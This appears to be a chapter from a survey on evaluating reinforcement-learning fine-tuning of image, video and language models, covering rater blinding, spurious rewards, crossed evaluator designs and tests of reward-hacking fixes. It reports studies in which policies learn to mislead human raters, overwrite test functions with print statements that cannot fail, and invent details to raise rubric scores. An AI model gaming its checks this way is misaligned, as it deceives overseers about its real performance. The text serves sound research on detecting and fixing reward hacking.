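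Even with an impartial rater and no ties, 30 prompts are too few to detect a modest preference. More prompts would fix that, but the annotator would still have a stake in the result. The protocol doesn't mention hiding the models' names or randomising the order, and someone who had worked with these models for months might recognise their pictures anyway. Han and colleagues disclose all of this, and the ratings reasonably describe what one of them saw, but they are weak evidence that other people would prefer ThermoDPO's pictures.

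### Epipolar-DPO's ratings

Kupyn, Uscidda and colleagues (2025), in *Epipolar Geometry Improves Video Generation Models*, collected human ratings of Epipolar-DPO, the method that VideoGPA used as a rival. Raters judged 54.1% of the base model's videos to be geometrically consistent, compared with 71.8% after training. They also compared videos from the two models directly:

| Comparison | Prefer trained model | Prefer base model |
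|---|---|---|
| Motion | 53.2% | 18.5% |
| Visual quality | 52.8% | 15.0% |
| Videos that were inconsistent before training | 60.4% | 7.5% |

The remaining ratings were presumably ties. Excluding them, the trained model won about 74% of the motion comparisons, and at that rate about 17 decisive comparisons would be enough to rule out an even split. The paper doesn't state how many people took part, how many videos they rated or whether they knew which model made each video. The motion preference is large enough to be convincing even from a small study, but only if the raters were blind.

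The last row is less impressive than it looks, because it includes only prompts on which the base model had failed. Even if training had changed nothing, a new video from the same model would be consistent about 54% of the time and would usually beat the failed one. The true rate would be somewhat lower than 54%, because the prompts a model fails on tend to be harder. To measure the benefit of training on these prompts, raters would also need to compare the failed videos with second attempts by the base model.

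The wording of the question also matters. Kupyn and colleagues say their raters focused on jitter and motion artefacts, and a calmer camera produces fewer of both. Training lowered VBench's motion score from 0.751 to 0.710, a small fall that is unlikely to explain the whole preference. Still, raters asked only about artefacts can share the geometric reward's bias towards still videos. Asking them separately whether the camera moved as the prompt requested would expose this bias.

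### When the output misleads the rater

Blinding keeps raters' expectations about a system from affecting their ratings, but a wrong answer can still convince a rater who doesn't know which system wrote it. As with an automatic judge, if training makes wrong answers more convincing, approval rises even when accuracy doesn't. The result would be a false gain even in a perfectly blinded study with thousands of comparisons.

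*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested for this effect. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), the reward is meant to reflect human approval. The experiment used reading questions from QuALITY and programming problems from APPS, because a program can check the answers to both. Expert raters recruited from universities and the freelance site Upwork judged outputs from before and after RLHF.

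The researchers measured how often outputs were correct, how often people accepted them, and how often people accepted wrong ones. For the last measure, they used only problems that both versions of the model got wrong. This restriction matters because a better model's remaining mistakes may be on harder problems, where errors are more difficult to spot. The paper reports that, on both tasks, RLHF made outputs more convincing to people out of proportion to any gain in correctness.

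The models in that experiment are old, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current ones, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the model. A policy rewarded for approval gets as much reward for a convincing mistake as for a correct answer. The risk is probably lower when the reward has little to do with human approval.

### Experts, time and checkable questions

Whether ordinary raters are good enough depends on what they have to notice. Most people can see a cupboard change shape, but many don't know that toothpaste is bad for burns. For medical answers or code, raters need enough expertise to recognise a mistake.

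Experts also need enough time to check the longest output. The medical answers in Mahmoud and colleagues' study nearly tripled in length during training, so a doctor with two minutes per pair might check the old answer properly and only skim the new one. If the new answer then wins, it may be because the doctor missed its errors. Raters also need access to the source text if an answer makes claims about it.

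Some questions are too broad for raters to answer reliably, even when they have time. To answer "Which answer is better?", each rater has to decide how much a false claim matters compared with a clear layout. Researchers can instead ask whether each cited paper exists, whether a function returns the right value for a given input, or whether the door at the end of a video is the same one as at the start. These questions take longer to answer and may not cover problems the researchers didn't anticipate, so they work best alongside a question about overall preference.

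Researchers can also test their raters, as they would an automatic evaluator, by planting errors in outputs from before and after training. If raters catch 80% of the planted errors in the old outputs and 60% in the new ones, the new style makes mistakes harder to spot, and part of any rise in approval may come from raters missing more errors.

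## Repeating the training with other base models and other rewards

Even a well-blinded study covers only the models trained for it, often a single base model with a single reward. To find out whether a result is more general, researchers repeat the training with a different base model or reward. Papers often use the term "ablation across backbones" for two different experiments, replacing the pretrained model in the policy or replacing the one in the evaluator.

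| What changes | What stays the same | What a repeated gain rules out |
|---|---|---|
| The base model that becomes the policy | The reward | A gain that depends on a peculiarity of one base model |
| The model inside the training evaluator | The base model | A gain that depends on one evaluator's private errors, if a held-out evaluator does the scoring |

Ma and colleagues varied the policy by training LoGo on three base models, while Shen and colleagues swapped EgoForge's evaluator. Neither experiment can replace the other, because a weakness in VGGT can distort the training of every base model, and an unusual base model can improve under almost any reward.

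### A coin toss as the reward

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found an extreme case of an unusual base model. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics, with five different rewards, each of which scored an answer 1 or 0. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems.

| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
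|---|---|---|
| True answers | The correct answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Wrong answers | A most common answer that is known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer in a box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

Rewarding the model by coin toss, which carries no information about mathematics, produced 74% of the gain from rewarding it with true answers. The format reward produced a smaller gain than the coin toss, 13.8 points. Researchers who had invented the format reward and tested it only on this model could have reported that gain as a success.

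Shao and colleagues repeated the training on eight more models. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved clearly under every reward except the random one. Llama 3 and OLMo2 models mostly stayed flat or got worse under the random and wrong-answer rewards. The OLMo2 models did improve when rewarded for matching true answers, so the training setup could help them. Two published methods, one that rewards agreement with the model's own majority answer and one that trains on a single example, also worked consistently on Qwen models but often failed on other families.

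### Why did it improve?

Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to a behavior they call code reasoning. The untrained model wrote Python code in 65% of its answers and guessed what the code would print, since it couldn't run it. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%.

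They also made the untrained model begin with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its accuracy by 15.0 points. The same opening cut the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. The format reward stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B when answers also had to avoid Python. But the wrong-answer reward still helped on MATH-500 under that restriction, so code reasoning can't be the whole explanation.

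A coin-toss reward pushes each behaviour up as often as down, so it is still odd that it should strengthen any habit. The proposed cause is **clipping**, a part of GRPO that limits how much one update can change the policy. Let $\rho$ be a token's new probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote the answer. With the limit set at 20%, GRPO ignores further upward pushes once $\rho$ exceeds 1.2 and further downward pushes once it drops below 0.8, but still applies pushes back towards the old probability.

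Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization*, illustrate the asymmetry with two examples. For a token with a probability of 0.5, the clipping limits are 0.4 and 0.6. The policy can reach both, so the corrections roughly cancel. For a token at 0.85, the limits are 0.68 and 1.02. No probability can exceed 1, so only the upward correction happens, and the model becomes more likely to write what it already tends to write. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, the consistent gain disappeared, and accuracy rose or fell by chance from run to run.

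Wu and colleagues accept that clipping has this effect but think it strengthens memorised answers more than code reasoning. When they showed Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, both rates were zero. Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems, and only correct rewards produced steady gains on them.

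This is strong evidence that the model had seen much of the test. It is weaker evidence against code reasoning, because the new problems also differ from the test in other ways. A typical answer is 8586.00036544592, and writing code without running it may not help much in calculating such a number. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), which studies Qwen2.5's internal layers, also favours memorisation and attributes the gains to shortcuts that retrieve stored answers.

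Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object instead to the scores that papers reported for models before training. They compared these scores with official or standardised evaluations, and argue that a model claimed to reason better after training should at least beat the untrained model with a few worked examples in its prompt. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is sensitive to prompts. In a follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao's team reported a 19.4% improvement on MATH-500 from an irrelevant prompt alone. Some of the gain from random rewards may therefore be accuracy that a different prompt would have recovered without training.

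Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute that either clipping or memorisation fully explains the gains from random rewards. They calculate that the clipping bias is too small to teach the model anything directly, and they report such gains on Llama and QwQ models too. They also cite experiments by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards didn't consistently help and sometimes did harm.

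Even a model's family doesn't reliably predict whether random rewards will raise its score. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that an OLMo-2 checkpoint rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% under random rewards, although its training questions were strings of random tokens below an instruction to solve a maths problem. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, concludes that the question is still open because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models.

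The practical conclusion is the same whichever explanation is correct. A coin toss contains no information about which answers are right, so the 21.4-point gain must come from what the base model already contained and how the algorithm brought it out. A gain on one base model may therefore reflect a property of that model rather than of the reward. In the conference version of *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues recommend testing several model families and including a spurious reward as a control. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rewarding true answers produced a gain 7.7 points larger than rewarding by coin toss. That difference is a better estimate of what the reward's information added than the full 29.1-point gain.

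### VGGRPO with two reconstructors

An and colleagues ran both kinds of ablation on VGGRPO. They trained two base models from the Wan family and compared several methods by epipolar error, which none of VGGRPO's rewards used:

| Training | Wan2.1, 1 billion parameters | Wan2.2, 5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.142 |
| Epipolar-DPO | 0.098 | 0.101 |
| VideoGPA | 0.105 | 0.098 |
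| VGGRPO | 0.102 | 0.093 |

Every method lowered the error on both models, but the ranking changed. Of the three methods, Epipolar-DPO came first on the small model and last on the large one. The differences between methods are small enough for chance to affect the ranking. Two sizes of Wan are also a weaker test than two unrelated generators would be.

In the other ablation, An and colleagues kept the 5-billion-parameter model and changed the reconstructor inside the reward. Their main version uses Any4D, which can handle moving objects. A small added network feeds the generator's compressed representation of a video directly into Any4D, which avoids the computation needed to produce the finished frames. They then built the same kind of reward on VGGT.

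An and colleagues trained one version of the model with Any4D and another with VGGT, and used neither reconstructor for scoring. Instead, they measured epipolar error on static scenes and used VideoReward to compare each trained model with the untrained one. Epipolar error fell from 0.142 to 0.093 with Any4D and to 0.090 with VGGT. The Any4D version won 59.6% of the VideoReward comparisons on visual quality and 67.2% on motion, both higher than the VGGT version's win rates.

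The gain in epipolar error therefore doesn't depend on a quirk of Any4D. The comparison is less useful for choosing between the reconstructors, because An and colleagues trained the VGGT version only on captions of static scenes. Those captions could explain both its slightly lower error on static scenes and its lower VideoReward scores. Both versions also had a reward for smooth camera motion, which improved the results even without the reprojection reward and may explain some of the agreement between them.

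### Crossing the evaluators

The VGGRPO comparison shows that two rewards both help, but not how far each policy learned to please its own reconstructor. A crossed design can measure that. Researchers train one policy on evaluator A and another on evaluator B, starting from the same base model. They then score both policies with A, with B and with a third evaluator, C, that neither training run used. Here are some invented gains:

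| Policy | Scored by A | Scored by B | Scored by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on A | +10 | +7 | +6 |
| Trained on B | +6 | +9 | +6 |

If each evaluator scored only the policy trained on it, the A-trained policy would appear better, by 10 to 9. But within each column, A scores the A-trained policy 4 points higher, B scores the B-trained policy 2 points higher, and C scores them equally. Comparing policies within a column also avoids the problem of scale, because both scores come from the same evaluator.

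Let $G_{XY}$ be the gain of the policy trained on X when Y scores it. The total advantage of being scored by one's own training evaluator is

$$(G_{AA} - G_{BA}) + (G_{BB} - G_{AB}) = (10 - 6) + (9 - 7) = 6$$

Adding the two differences requires A and B to be on a comparable scale, but it cancels out any real difference in quality between the policies. If the B-trained policy were 3 points better, its scores under both A and B would rise by 3. The A-trained policy's lead under A would fall from 4 to 1, and the B-trained policy's lead under B would rise from 2 to 5, so the sum would still be 6.

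C helps to divide that total. Since C rates the policies equally, the 4 and the 2 are reasonable estimates of how much private error each policy learned to exploit. This only works if C is about equally independent of A and B. If C shares training data with A, it may also share A's errors and overrate the A-trained policy. C's 6 points can still include errors that all three evaluators share.

The earlier comparison of VideoGPA with Epipolar-DPO was a small crossed table with no C column. Epipolar-DPO, which was trained on epipolar error, did not score better on it than VideoGPA. For VGGRPO, An and colleagues' comparison of reconstructors includes both policies but only the C columns. Scoring the existing videos with the full Any4D and VGGT models would fill in the other columns.

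### Seeds, algorithms and cost

Training runs differ by chance, because a random seed determines such things as the order of the prompts and which outputs the policy samples. Suppose the gain varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of $2\sqrt{2}$, or 2.8 points, so even the 4-point difference in column A could be luck. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$ when the standard deviation is $\sigma$, researchers need about

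$$n = \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs of each policy. That is four runs each for a difference of 4 points and 16 each for a difference of 2. More test prompts can't replace them, because they only measure the same run more precisely.

The crossed table partly protects against this kind of luck. If a seed happens to produce a better policy, its whole row rises, and the increase cancels out of the 6-point total. The design still needs repeated runs, because the increase does not cancel when a seed happens to produce a policy that exploits A.

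The training algorithm can matter as much as the reward. The consistent gains from coin-toss rewards depended on GRPO's clipping. VideoGPA used DPO, which learned from a fixed set of videos made by the generator before training. GRPO keeps scoring new outputs as the policy changes, which gives the policy more chances to find an exploit, so a reward that seems safe with DPO may not be safe with GRPO.

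Few teams have the compute to run every combination, but adding an evaluator (a column in the table) takes much less than adding a base model or training reward (a row), which requires a whole training run. VGGRPO generates 64 videos per prompt, and computing the reward for four of them takes 41 seconds. One prompt therefore needs about 11 minutes of reward computation if the batches run one after another, not counting the time to generate the videos or update the policy. Scoring all 390 test videos once would take about an hour and a half, even at the slower rate of 55 seconds for four videos that An and colleagues measured for rewards that need finished frames.

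The team should first score its existing policy with as many independent evaluators as it can. If it can then do one more training run, the best choice depends on what it wants to test. To support a claim that the reward works in general, it should train a base model from another family with a new seed. A similar gain would suggest that the result holds across both changes, but if the gain disappeared, the team would need further runs to find out why. If it suspects that the base model improves under any reward, it should run a control with rewards assigned by coin toss. Training a policy on B is most useful if the team suspects that the first policy exploited A.

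Extra runs are cheaper with smaller base models, but they can miss errors in the reward that a more capable model could exploit. *Checking the Checkers* notes that a policy can't exploit an error if it is too weak to produce the output that triggers it. Llama-3.1-8B also resisted reward hacking in an experiment where Qwen models of similar size did not. So even if one model doesn't hack the reward, a more capable one may.

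### Stable hacks

A result that holds up when the training is repeated is stable, but it can still come from reward hacking. Mahmoud and colleagues trained policies of three sizes with the weak medical judge, and reward hacking occurred at every size because the flaw was in the judge.

Changing the evaluator doesn't help either if the replacement has the same flaw, as VGGT, Any4D and epipolar error do when the camera stands still. The crossed table would then show large gains in every cell and no sign that either evaluator gave higher scores to the policy trained on it.

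## Testing whether a fix removed the hacking

If a policy hacks its reward every time researchers repeat the training, they have to change the reward, the data or the training itself. Such a fix needs a stricter test than a reward gain does, because it can seem to work without removing the hacking. It may only slow training down, so that the test ends before the policy reaches the exploit. It may close one exploit and leave another that nobody measures. Researchers may also test the fix with the same evaluator they used to define the problem. LoGo, for example, used HPSv3 to detect the loss of image quality, to provide the reward for the fix and to score the result.

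### The runs to compare

A test of a fix needs at least three models: the base model, a policy trained without the fix (the unrepaired run) and a policy trained with it (the repaired run). Without the base model for comparison, a fix that stops the policy from learning anything can appear to have removed the hacking completely. In an invented example, the base model scores 40 on both the training reward and the held-out score.

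| Run | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired | 60 / 50 | 80 / 45 | 90 / 38 |
| Fix A | 50 / 45 | 60 / 50 | 80 / 45 |
| Fix B | 60 / 51 | 80 / 54 | 90 / 56 |

At step 200, both fixes beat the unrepaired run on the held-out score. But fix A only halves the speed of training. Its policy at step 400 matches the unrepaired policy at step 200, and it will probably keep getting worse. Comparing the runs at equal training reward shows this. At a reward of 80, fix A and the unrepaired run both have a held-out score of 45, while fix B has 54.

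Many fixes change the reward, so researchers should calculate the original reward for every run. A repaired run may never reach the unrepaired run's highest reward, because part of that reward came from the exploit. Researchers can then compare the runs over the range of rewards that both reached.

### Rubric Dropout

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, made most of these comparisons for a rubric reward. Many rubrics contain generic criteria such as "well-organized", so a policy that opens every answer with a bulleted summary can earn the same credit on every prompt. Their fix leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step:

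$$R = \frac{\sum_k m_k\, w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k m_k\, w_k}$$

The weights $w_k$ and verdicts $g_k$ are the same as in an ordinary rubric reward. The new term, $m_k$, is 1 if criterion $k$ is kept and 0 if it is dropped, and at least three criteria are always kept. All 16 answers to a prompt are scored on the same criteria because GRPO compares them with each other. The next step uses a new random selection of criteria.

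Suppose two answers each beat their group's average by 6 points. One gets all 6 from a single criterion, and the other gets 1 point from each of six. If each criterion independently has a 50% chance of being dropped, both leads average 3 points. But the first lead is either 6 or 0, so its standard deviation is 3, while the second's is about 1.2. This noise should slow the learning of one-criterion tricks more than it slows broad improvement, though Yang and colleagues call this an intuition, not an established mechanism.

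Qwen3 models of three sizes were trained on medical and science prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from another family, graded the same answers to prompts from two other benchmarks, HealthBench-Hard and ResearchQA. For the 8-billion-parameter model trained without the fix, the HealthBench-Hard score given by Claude peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the score given by GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%.

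These are the results for that model size. All columns except the peak are averages over steps 400 to 600. A criterion counts as over-credited if GPT-4o-mini accepts it and Claude rejects it.

| Run | Claude's peak score | Claude's later score | Gap between judges | Over-credited criteria | Training reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, no dropout | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.3 | 40.4 | 98.0 |
| Medicine, 30% dropout | 30.9 | 29.2 | 38.7 | 38.9 | 97.8 |
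| Medicine, 50% dropout | 31.5 | 30.1 | 38.4 | 37.2 | 97.6 |
| Science, no dropout | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.2 | 37.3 | 94.8 |
| Science, 30% dropout | 69.4 | 56.8 | 29.9 | 29.8 | 96.3 |
| Science, 50% dropout | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5 | 29.5 | 95.7 |

GPT-4o-mini rarely rejects a criterion that Claude accepts, so the gap and the over-credited share are nearly the same measurement and shouldn't count as two pieces of evidence.

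Dropout reduced the hacking but did not remove it. In science, Claude's score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 without dropout and 16.4 points with 50% dropout, so the fix prevented about a quarter of the fall. The two runs also had similar peak scores, so a developer who could stop the run without dropout at its peak would get most of the benefit, but they couldn't identify that peak from the training judge's score.

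### Was training merely slower?

The training reward, calculated on the full rubric, was about the same with and without dropout. This is weak evidence that the runs had progressed equally far, because rewards near the ceiling barely distinguish checkpoints. The answers to the benchmark prompts at step 600 are more informative. In science, the training judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted 89.5% of criteria without dropout and 88.3% with 50% dropout, while Claude, the stronger judge, accepted 46.0% without dropout and 53.4% with it.

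Yang and colleagues also compared the runs at equal over-crediting. When 40% of medical criteria were over-credited, Claude's score was 28.5% without dropout and 31.3% with it. In science, at 35%, the scores were 50.8% and 52.5%. If dropout had only slowed training, the scores would have been the same. But the science advantage is 1.7 points at equal over-crediting, compared with 7.0 at equal steps, so much of the benefit comes from hacking less at a given step. When they extended training from 1.3 to two passes through the data, the runs without dropout stayed behind, which suggests that dropout does more than briefly postpone the decline.

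Chance is a bigger concern, because nearly every setting had only one run. The exception is the 4-billion-parameter medical model, which had two runs with 50% dropout. Claude's later score was 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in the other, compared with 23.2 without dropout. The main results use the 26.2 and report a gain of 3.0 points, but the other run would have given a loss of 0.1.

The results together are more convincing than any single run. In all six combinations of subject and model size, the average of the two dropout runs beat the unrepaired run. If dropout did nothing, that would happen about 1 time in 64. Another change to the reward, which gave extra weight to the criteria that best separated the answers, lowered Claude's medical score to 27.0. The training reward with this change was 97.7, so the reward alone would not have revealed the harm.

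Yang and colleagues caution that the stronger judge's scores are not ground truth, and that a bias that varies with the kind of answer could distort their comparison. Both judges also grade with rubrics, so removing the rubrics could reverse the result, as it did for Mahmoud and colleagues.

### Planting a known bias

Researchers can get closer to a true score by creating the fault themselves. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment called CHERRL for this purpose (they are not the team behind World-R1). The reward is

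$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b$$

where $J_{\text{clean}}$ is an ordinary judge's rubric score, and $b$ is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature, such as self-praise, and 0 otherwise. The bonus $\alpha$ was 0.5 in the main runs. The policy trains on the sum, but researchers can see both parts. Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight combinations of feature and dataset.

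These are the benchmark scores after training on medical prompts:

| Reward | HealthBench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 42.8 | 10.3 |
| Clean score only | 47.4 | 10.6 |
| With a bonus for certain closing phrases | 44.4 | 10.5 |
| With a bonus for a reassuring tone | 43.2 | 10.7 |
| With a bonus for self-praise | 36.1 | 8.5 |

Two of the policies that hacked the reward still scored higher on HealthBench than the base model, but the clean run shows they would have improved more without the planted bias. The hacked and clean policies scored almost the same on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark graded by a language model.

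With a clean run available, researchers can calculate how much of the damage a fix repairs:

$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{\text{repaired} - \text{unrepaired}}{\text{clean} - \text{unrepaired}}$$

A fix that raised the self-praise policy's HealthBench score from 36.1 to 45 would recover 8.9 of the 11.3 points lost, or 79%. Wang and colleagues tested methods of detecting when hacking starts and left fixes to future work.

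Their results show that a change can delay hacking without removing it. With a bonus of 0.5 for closing phrases such as "feel free", the phrases appeared in 60% of high-scoring medical answers by step 111. With a bonus of 0.3, they did not reach 20% until step 139, but they reached 60% by step 168. A researcher who cut the bonus to 0.3 and stopped at step 120 might have mistakenly reported success. Self-praise took hold only after step 450 in both datasets, so its absence at step 300 is not evidence that a fix worked.

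To check the clean score, two authors split 24 evaluation steps and graded the answers with the judge's rubrics. Their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about a fifth of the bonus, so the clean score is accurate enough to reveal a large divergence. But an average absolute error doesn't show whether the judge became too generous as the policy changed, and because the two raters graded different steps, their agreement can't be measured. The clean judge is also the same model as the biased one, Qwen3.5-27B, so it keeps any biases that model already had.

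### Measuring cheating and ability separately

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained small language models on programming problems and let them overwrite the function that runs the tests. Code that compiled earned 0.5 points, and passing all the tests earned another 3. The models first wrote new tests that their own solutions failed. They then tried to solve the problems honestly but rarely succeeded. From about step 25 they went back to overwriting the tests, this time with print statements that could not fail. Someone checking at step 20 would have seen cheating decline even though no fix had been applied.

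Their fix uses the policy's internal activations. From 60 pairs of sentences that differed in whether they described taking a shortcut, they calculated a direction associated with shortcuts. If an attempt's activations lie $z$ standard deviations further along that direction than average, with $z > 0$, its reward $r$ becomes

$$r' = r\left(1 - \frac{\alpha}{1 + e^{-z}}\right)$$

A successful cheat earns 3.5 points. At $z = 1$, it keeps 0.9 points if $\alpha$ is 1, which is more than the 0.5 points for honest code that fails. If $\alpha$ is 2, it ends up with −1.6 points. This probably explains why cheating fell from 84.0% to 24.9% when Wu and Tang raised $\alpha$ from 1 to 2.

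After training, they measured cheating with the test function still open to changes, and ability with it locked. These are the results for Phi-4-mini:

| Training | Cheating, tests open | Problems solved, tests locked |
|---|---|---|
| Tests open, no fix | 99.9% | 1.2% |
| Shortcut direction blocked during generation | 72.3% | 6.1% |
| Fixed deduction for shortcut activations | 64.8% | 4.2% |
| Penalty from a language-model judge | 31.6% | 8.1% |
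| Reward multiplied as in the formula | 24.9% | 12.0% |
| Tests locked, no fix | 2.5% | 15.2% |

The fixed deduction reduced cheating more than blocking the direction did, but left the policy less able to solve problems, so ranking the fixes by cheating alone would be misleading. The best fix recovered 77% of the lost ability, since $(12.0 - 1.2)/(15.2 - 1.2) = 0.77$, although the policy still cheated on a quarter of problems. Because the fix penalises the shortcut activations, lower activations would have been poor evidence that the cheating was gone. Wu and Tang avoided this circularity by counting overwritten tests. Their comparison lacks scores for the untrained models, so we can't tell how much any of the policies learned.

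### When the hacking moves elsewhere

Separate measures also help with **displaced hacking**, where a fix suppresses one exploit and the policy switches to another. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes deliberately tuned test environments in which penalties failed to suppress a version of the hack that the detector couldn't identify. Counting only the original exploit would miss this, so researchers also need to test the ability that training was meant to improve.

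That test should report each component score separately. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), a policy learned to fill biographies with invented dates and places. The combined score still looked high, even though the correctness score fell from 0.23 to 0.11, because the detail score rose from 0.30 to 0.96.

### A reward model that changes during training

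Another kind of fix updates the reward model as the policy changes. In *CORE*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) did this for the video generator Wan2.1, using a reward model that takes Wan2.1's compressed representation of a video as input. When they kept the reward model fixed, the reward rose from 0.636 to 0.742 over 1,000 steps, while the share of videos with substantial motion fell from 68% to 28%.

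CORE updates the reward model ten times for each update of the generator. It minimises

$$\log\left(1 + e^{\ell_g - \ell_+}\right) + \frac{1}{2}\log\left(1 + e^{\ell_- - \ell_+}\right)$$

where $\ell_g$, $\ell_+$ and $\ell_-$ are its scores for a generated video, a good real video and a worse real video. The first term teaches it to prefer good real videos to the generator's latest output. The second keeps it sensitive to quality, so that it doesn't just learn to recognise generated videos. The generator's reward loss disappears once its video scores as high as the matching real one.

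The reward can't measure progress here because its scale keeps changing, as it does when a reconstructor trains alongside the policy. Su and colleagues therefore used two public benchmarks outside the training loop. The total score rose from 83.96 to 84.92 on VBench and from 56.3 to 58.03 on VBench-2.0. The VBench-2.0 result is better evidence, because they had also used VBench measures to compare reward model and training objective designs. They report no human ratings.

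The detailed results leave some doubt about the size of the gain. In the main comparison, CORE averages 84.05 on six VBench measures at step 600, against 81.38 for the untrained generator. The appendix lists two runs of the full method at the same step, and their averages work out at 81.0 and 81.4. Neither matches the main result or shows a clear gain over the untrained generator. The results for CORE also stop at step 600, so they can't rule out a later collapse. A simpler version with an updated reward model fell from an average of 83.60 at step 300 to 73.42 by step 750.

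*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports that retraining a reward model on newly discovered exploits failed to prevent hacking in counselling and creative writing. The model's accuracy on its usual test set barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%, and did not indicate whether the retrained model would resist exploitation. Adding penalties for exploits as they appeared during training worked better.

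### How researchers use up a held-out evaluator

An evaluator stops being held out when researchers use its scores to choose a checkpoint or tune a fix. If they try several equally good settings and the scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the highest score will beat the average by about $1.2\sigma$ for five settings and $1.9\sigma$ for twenty.

Yang and colleagues compared five dropout fractions this way using Claude's medical scores, and the best, 50%, gained 2.0 points. The few repeated runs, all on the smaller 4-billion-parameter model, suggest $\sigma$ is roughly 1.6 points. Luck alone would then put the best of five about 1.9 points above their average. The science results are stronger evidence, because they tried only two fractions for science and both gained more than 6 points on the largest model.

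Wu and Tang chose $\alpha = 2$ using Phi-4-mini's cheating and ability, the same measures they report as results for that model. They kept that setting for Llama-3.2-3B, so its results are a cleaner test. Cheating in that model fell from 78.9% to 15.1%.

A team that tries twenty versions of a fix and keeps the one that scores best will tend to keep one that its evaluator overrates. Testing on more prompts reduces the overrating due to luck, but not the overrating due to the evaluator's systematic errors. The team therefore needs a development evaluator for all its choices and a final evaluator that it uses once, on new prompts. If the team changes the fix in response to a disappointing final result, the final evaluator has become a development evaluator, and the next version needs a new final evaluator.

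### A plan for one fix

Suppose a medical policy's answers have tripled in length, and doctors find more serious errors in them. A team wants to subtract reward for every sentence after the tenth. It could test the fix like this:

1. Before training, choose the main measure, such as the share of answers in which doctors find no serious error, and reserve 400 prompts for it.
2. Train four policies with the penalty and four without, using different seeds. Continue to at least twice the step at which the unrepaired runs peak on the development evaluator.
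3. Every 20 steps, score the same stored answers with the original reward and with a judge from another family. Also give each policy a medical exam with known answers.
4. Use the development scores to set the penalty and choose checkpoints, with the same rule for both groups. Compare the groups at equal steps and at equal original reward.
5. Read the answers on which the two judges disagree most, and look for new tricks. The policy might pack twenty claims into ten long sentences.
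6. Have doctors grade the reserved prompts once, without knowing which policy wrote each answer. Include the base model and the unrepaired policies at both their best and final checkpoints.

The invented results might look like this:

| Policy | Original reward | Development judge | Answers without a serious error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40 | 45 | 70% |
| Unrepaired, final checkpoint | 90 | 48 | 58% |
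| Unrepaired, best checkpoint | 70 | 58 | 71% |
| Repaired | 85 | 60 | 72% |

With 400 answers per policy, each difference in the last column has a margin of error of about 6 points. The repaired policy is clearly safer than the final unrepaired one, so the team can conclude that the penalty prevents the late decline, but not that the repaired policy is safer than the base model or that the penalty works better than stopping the original training early.
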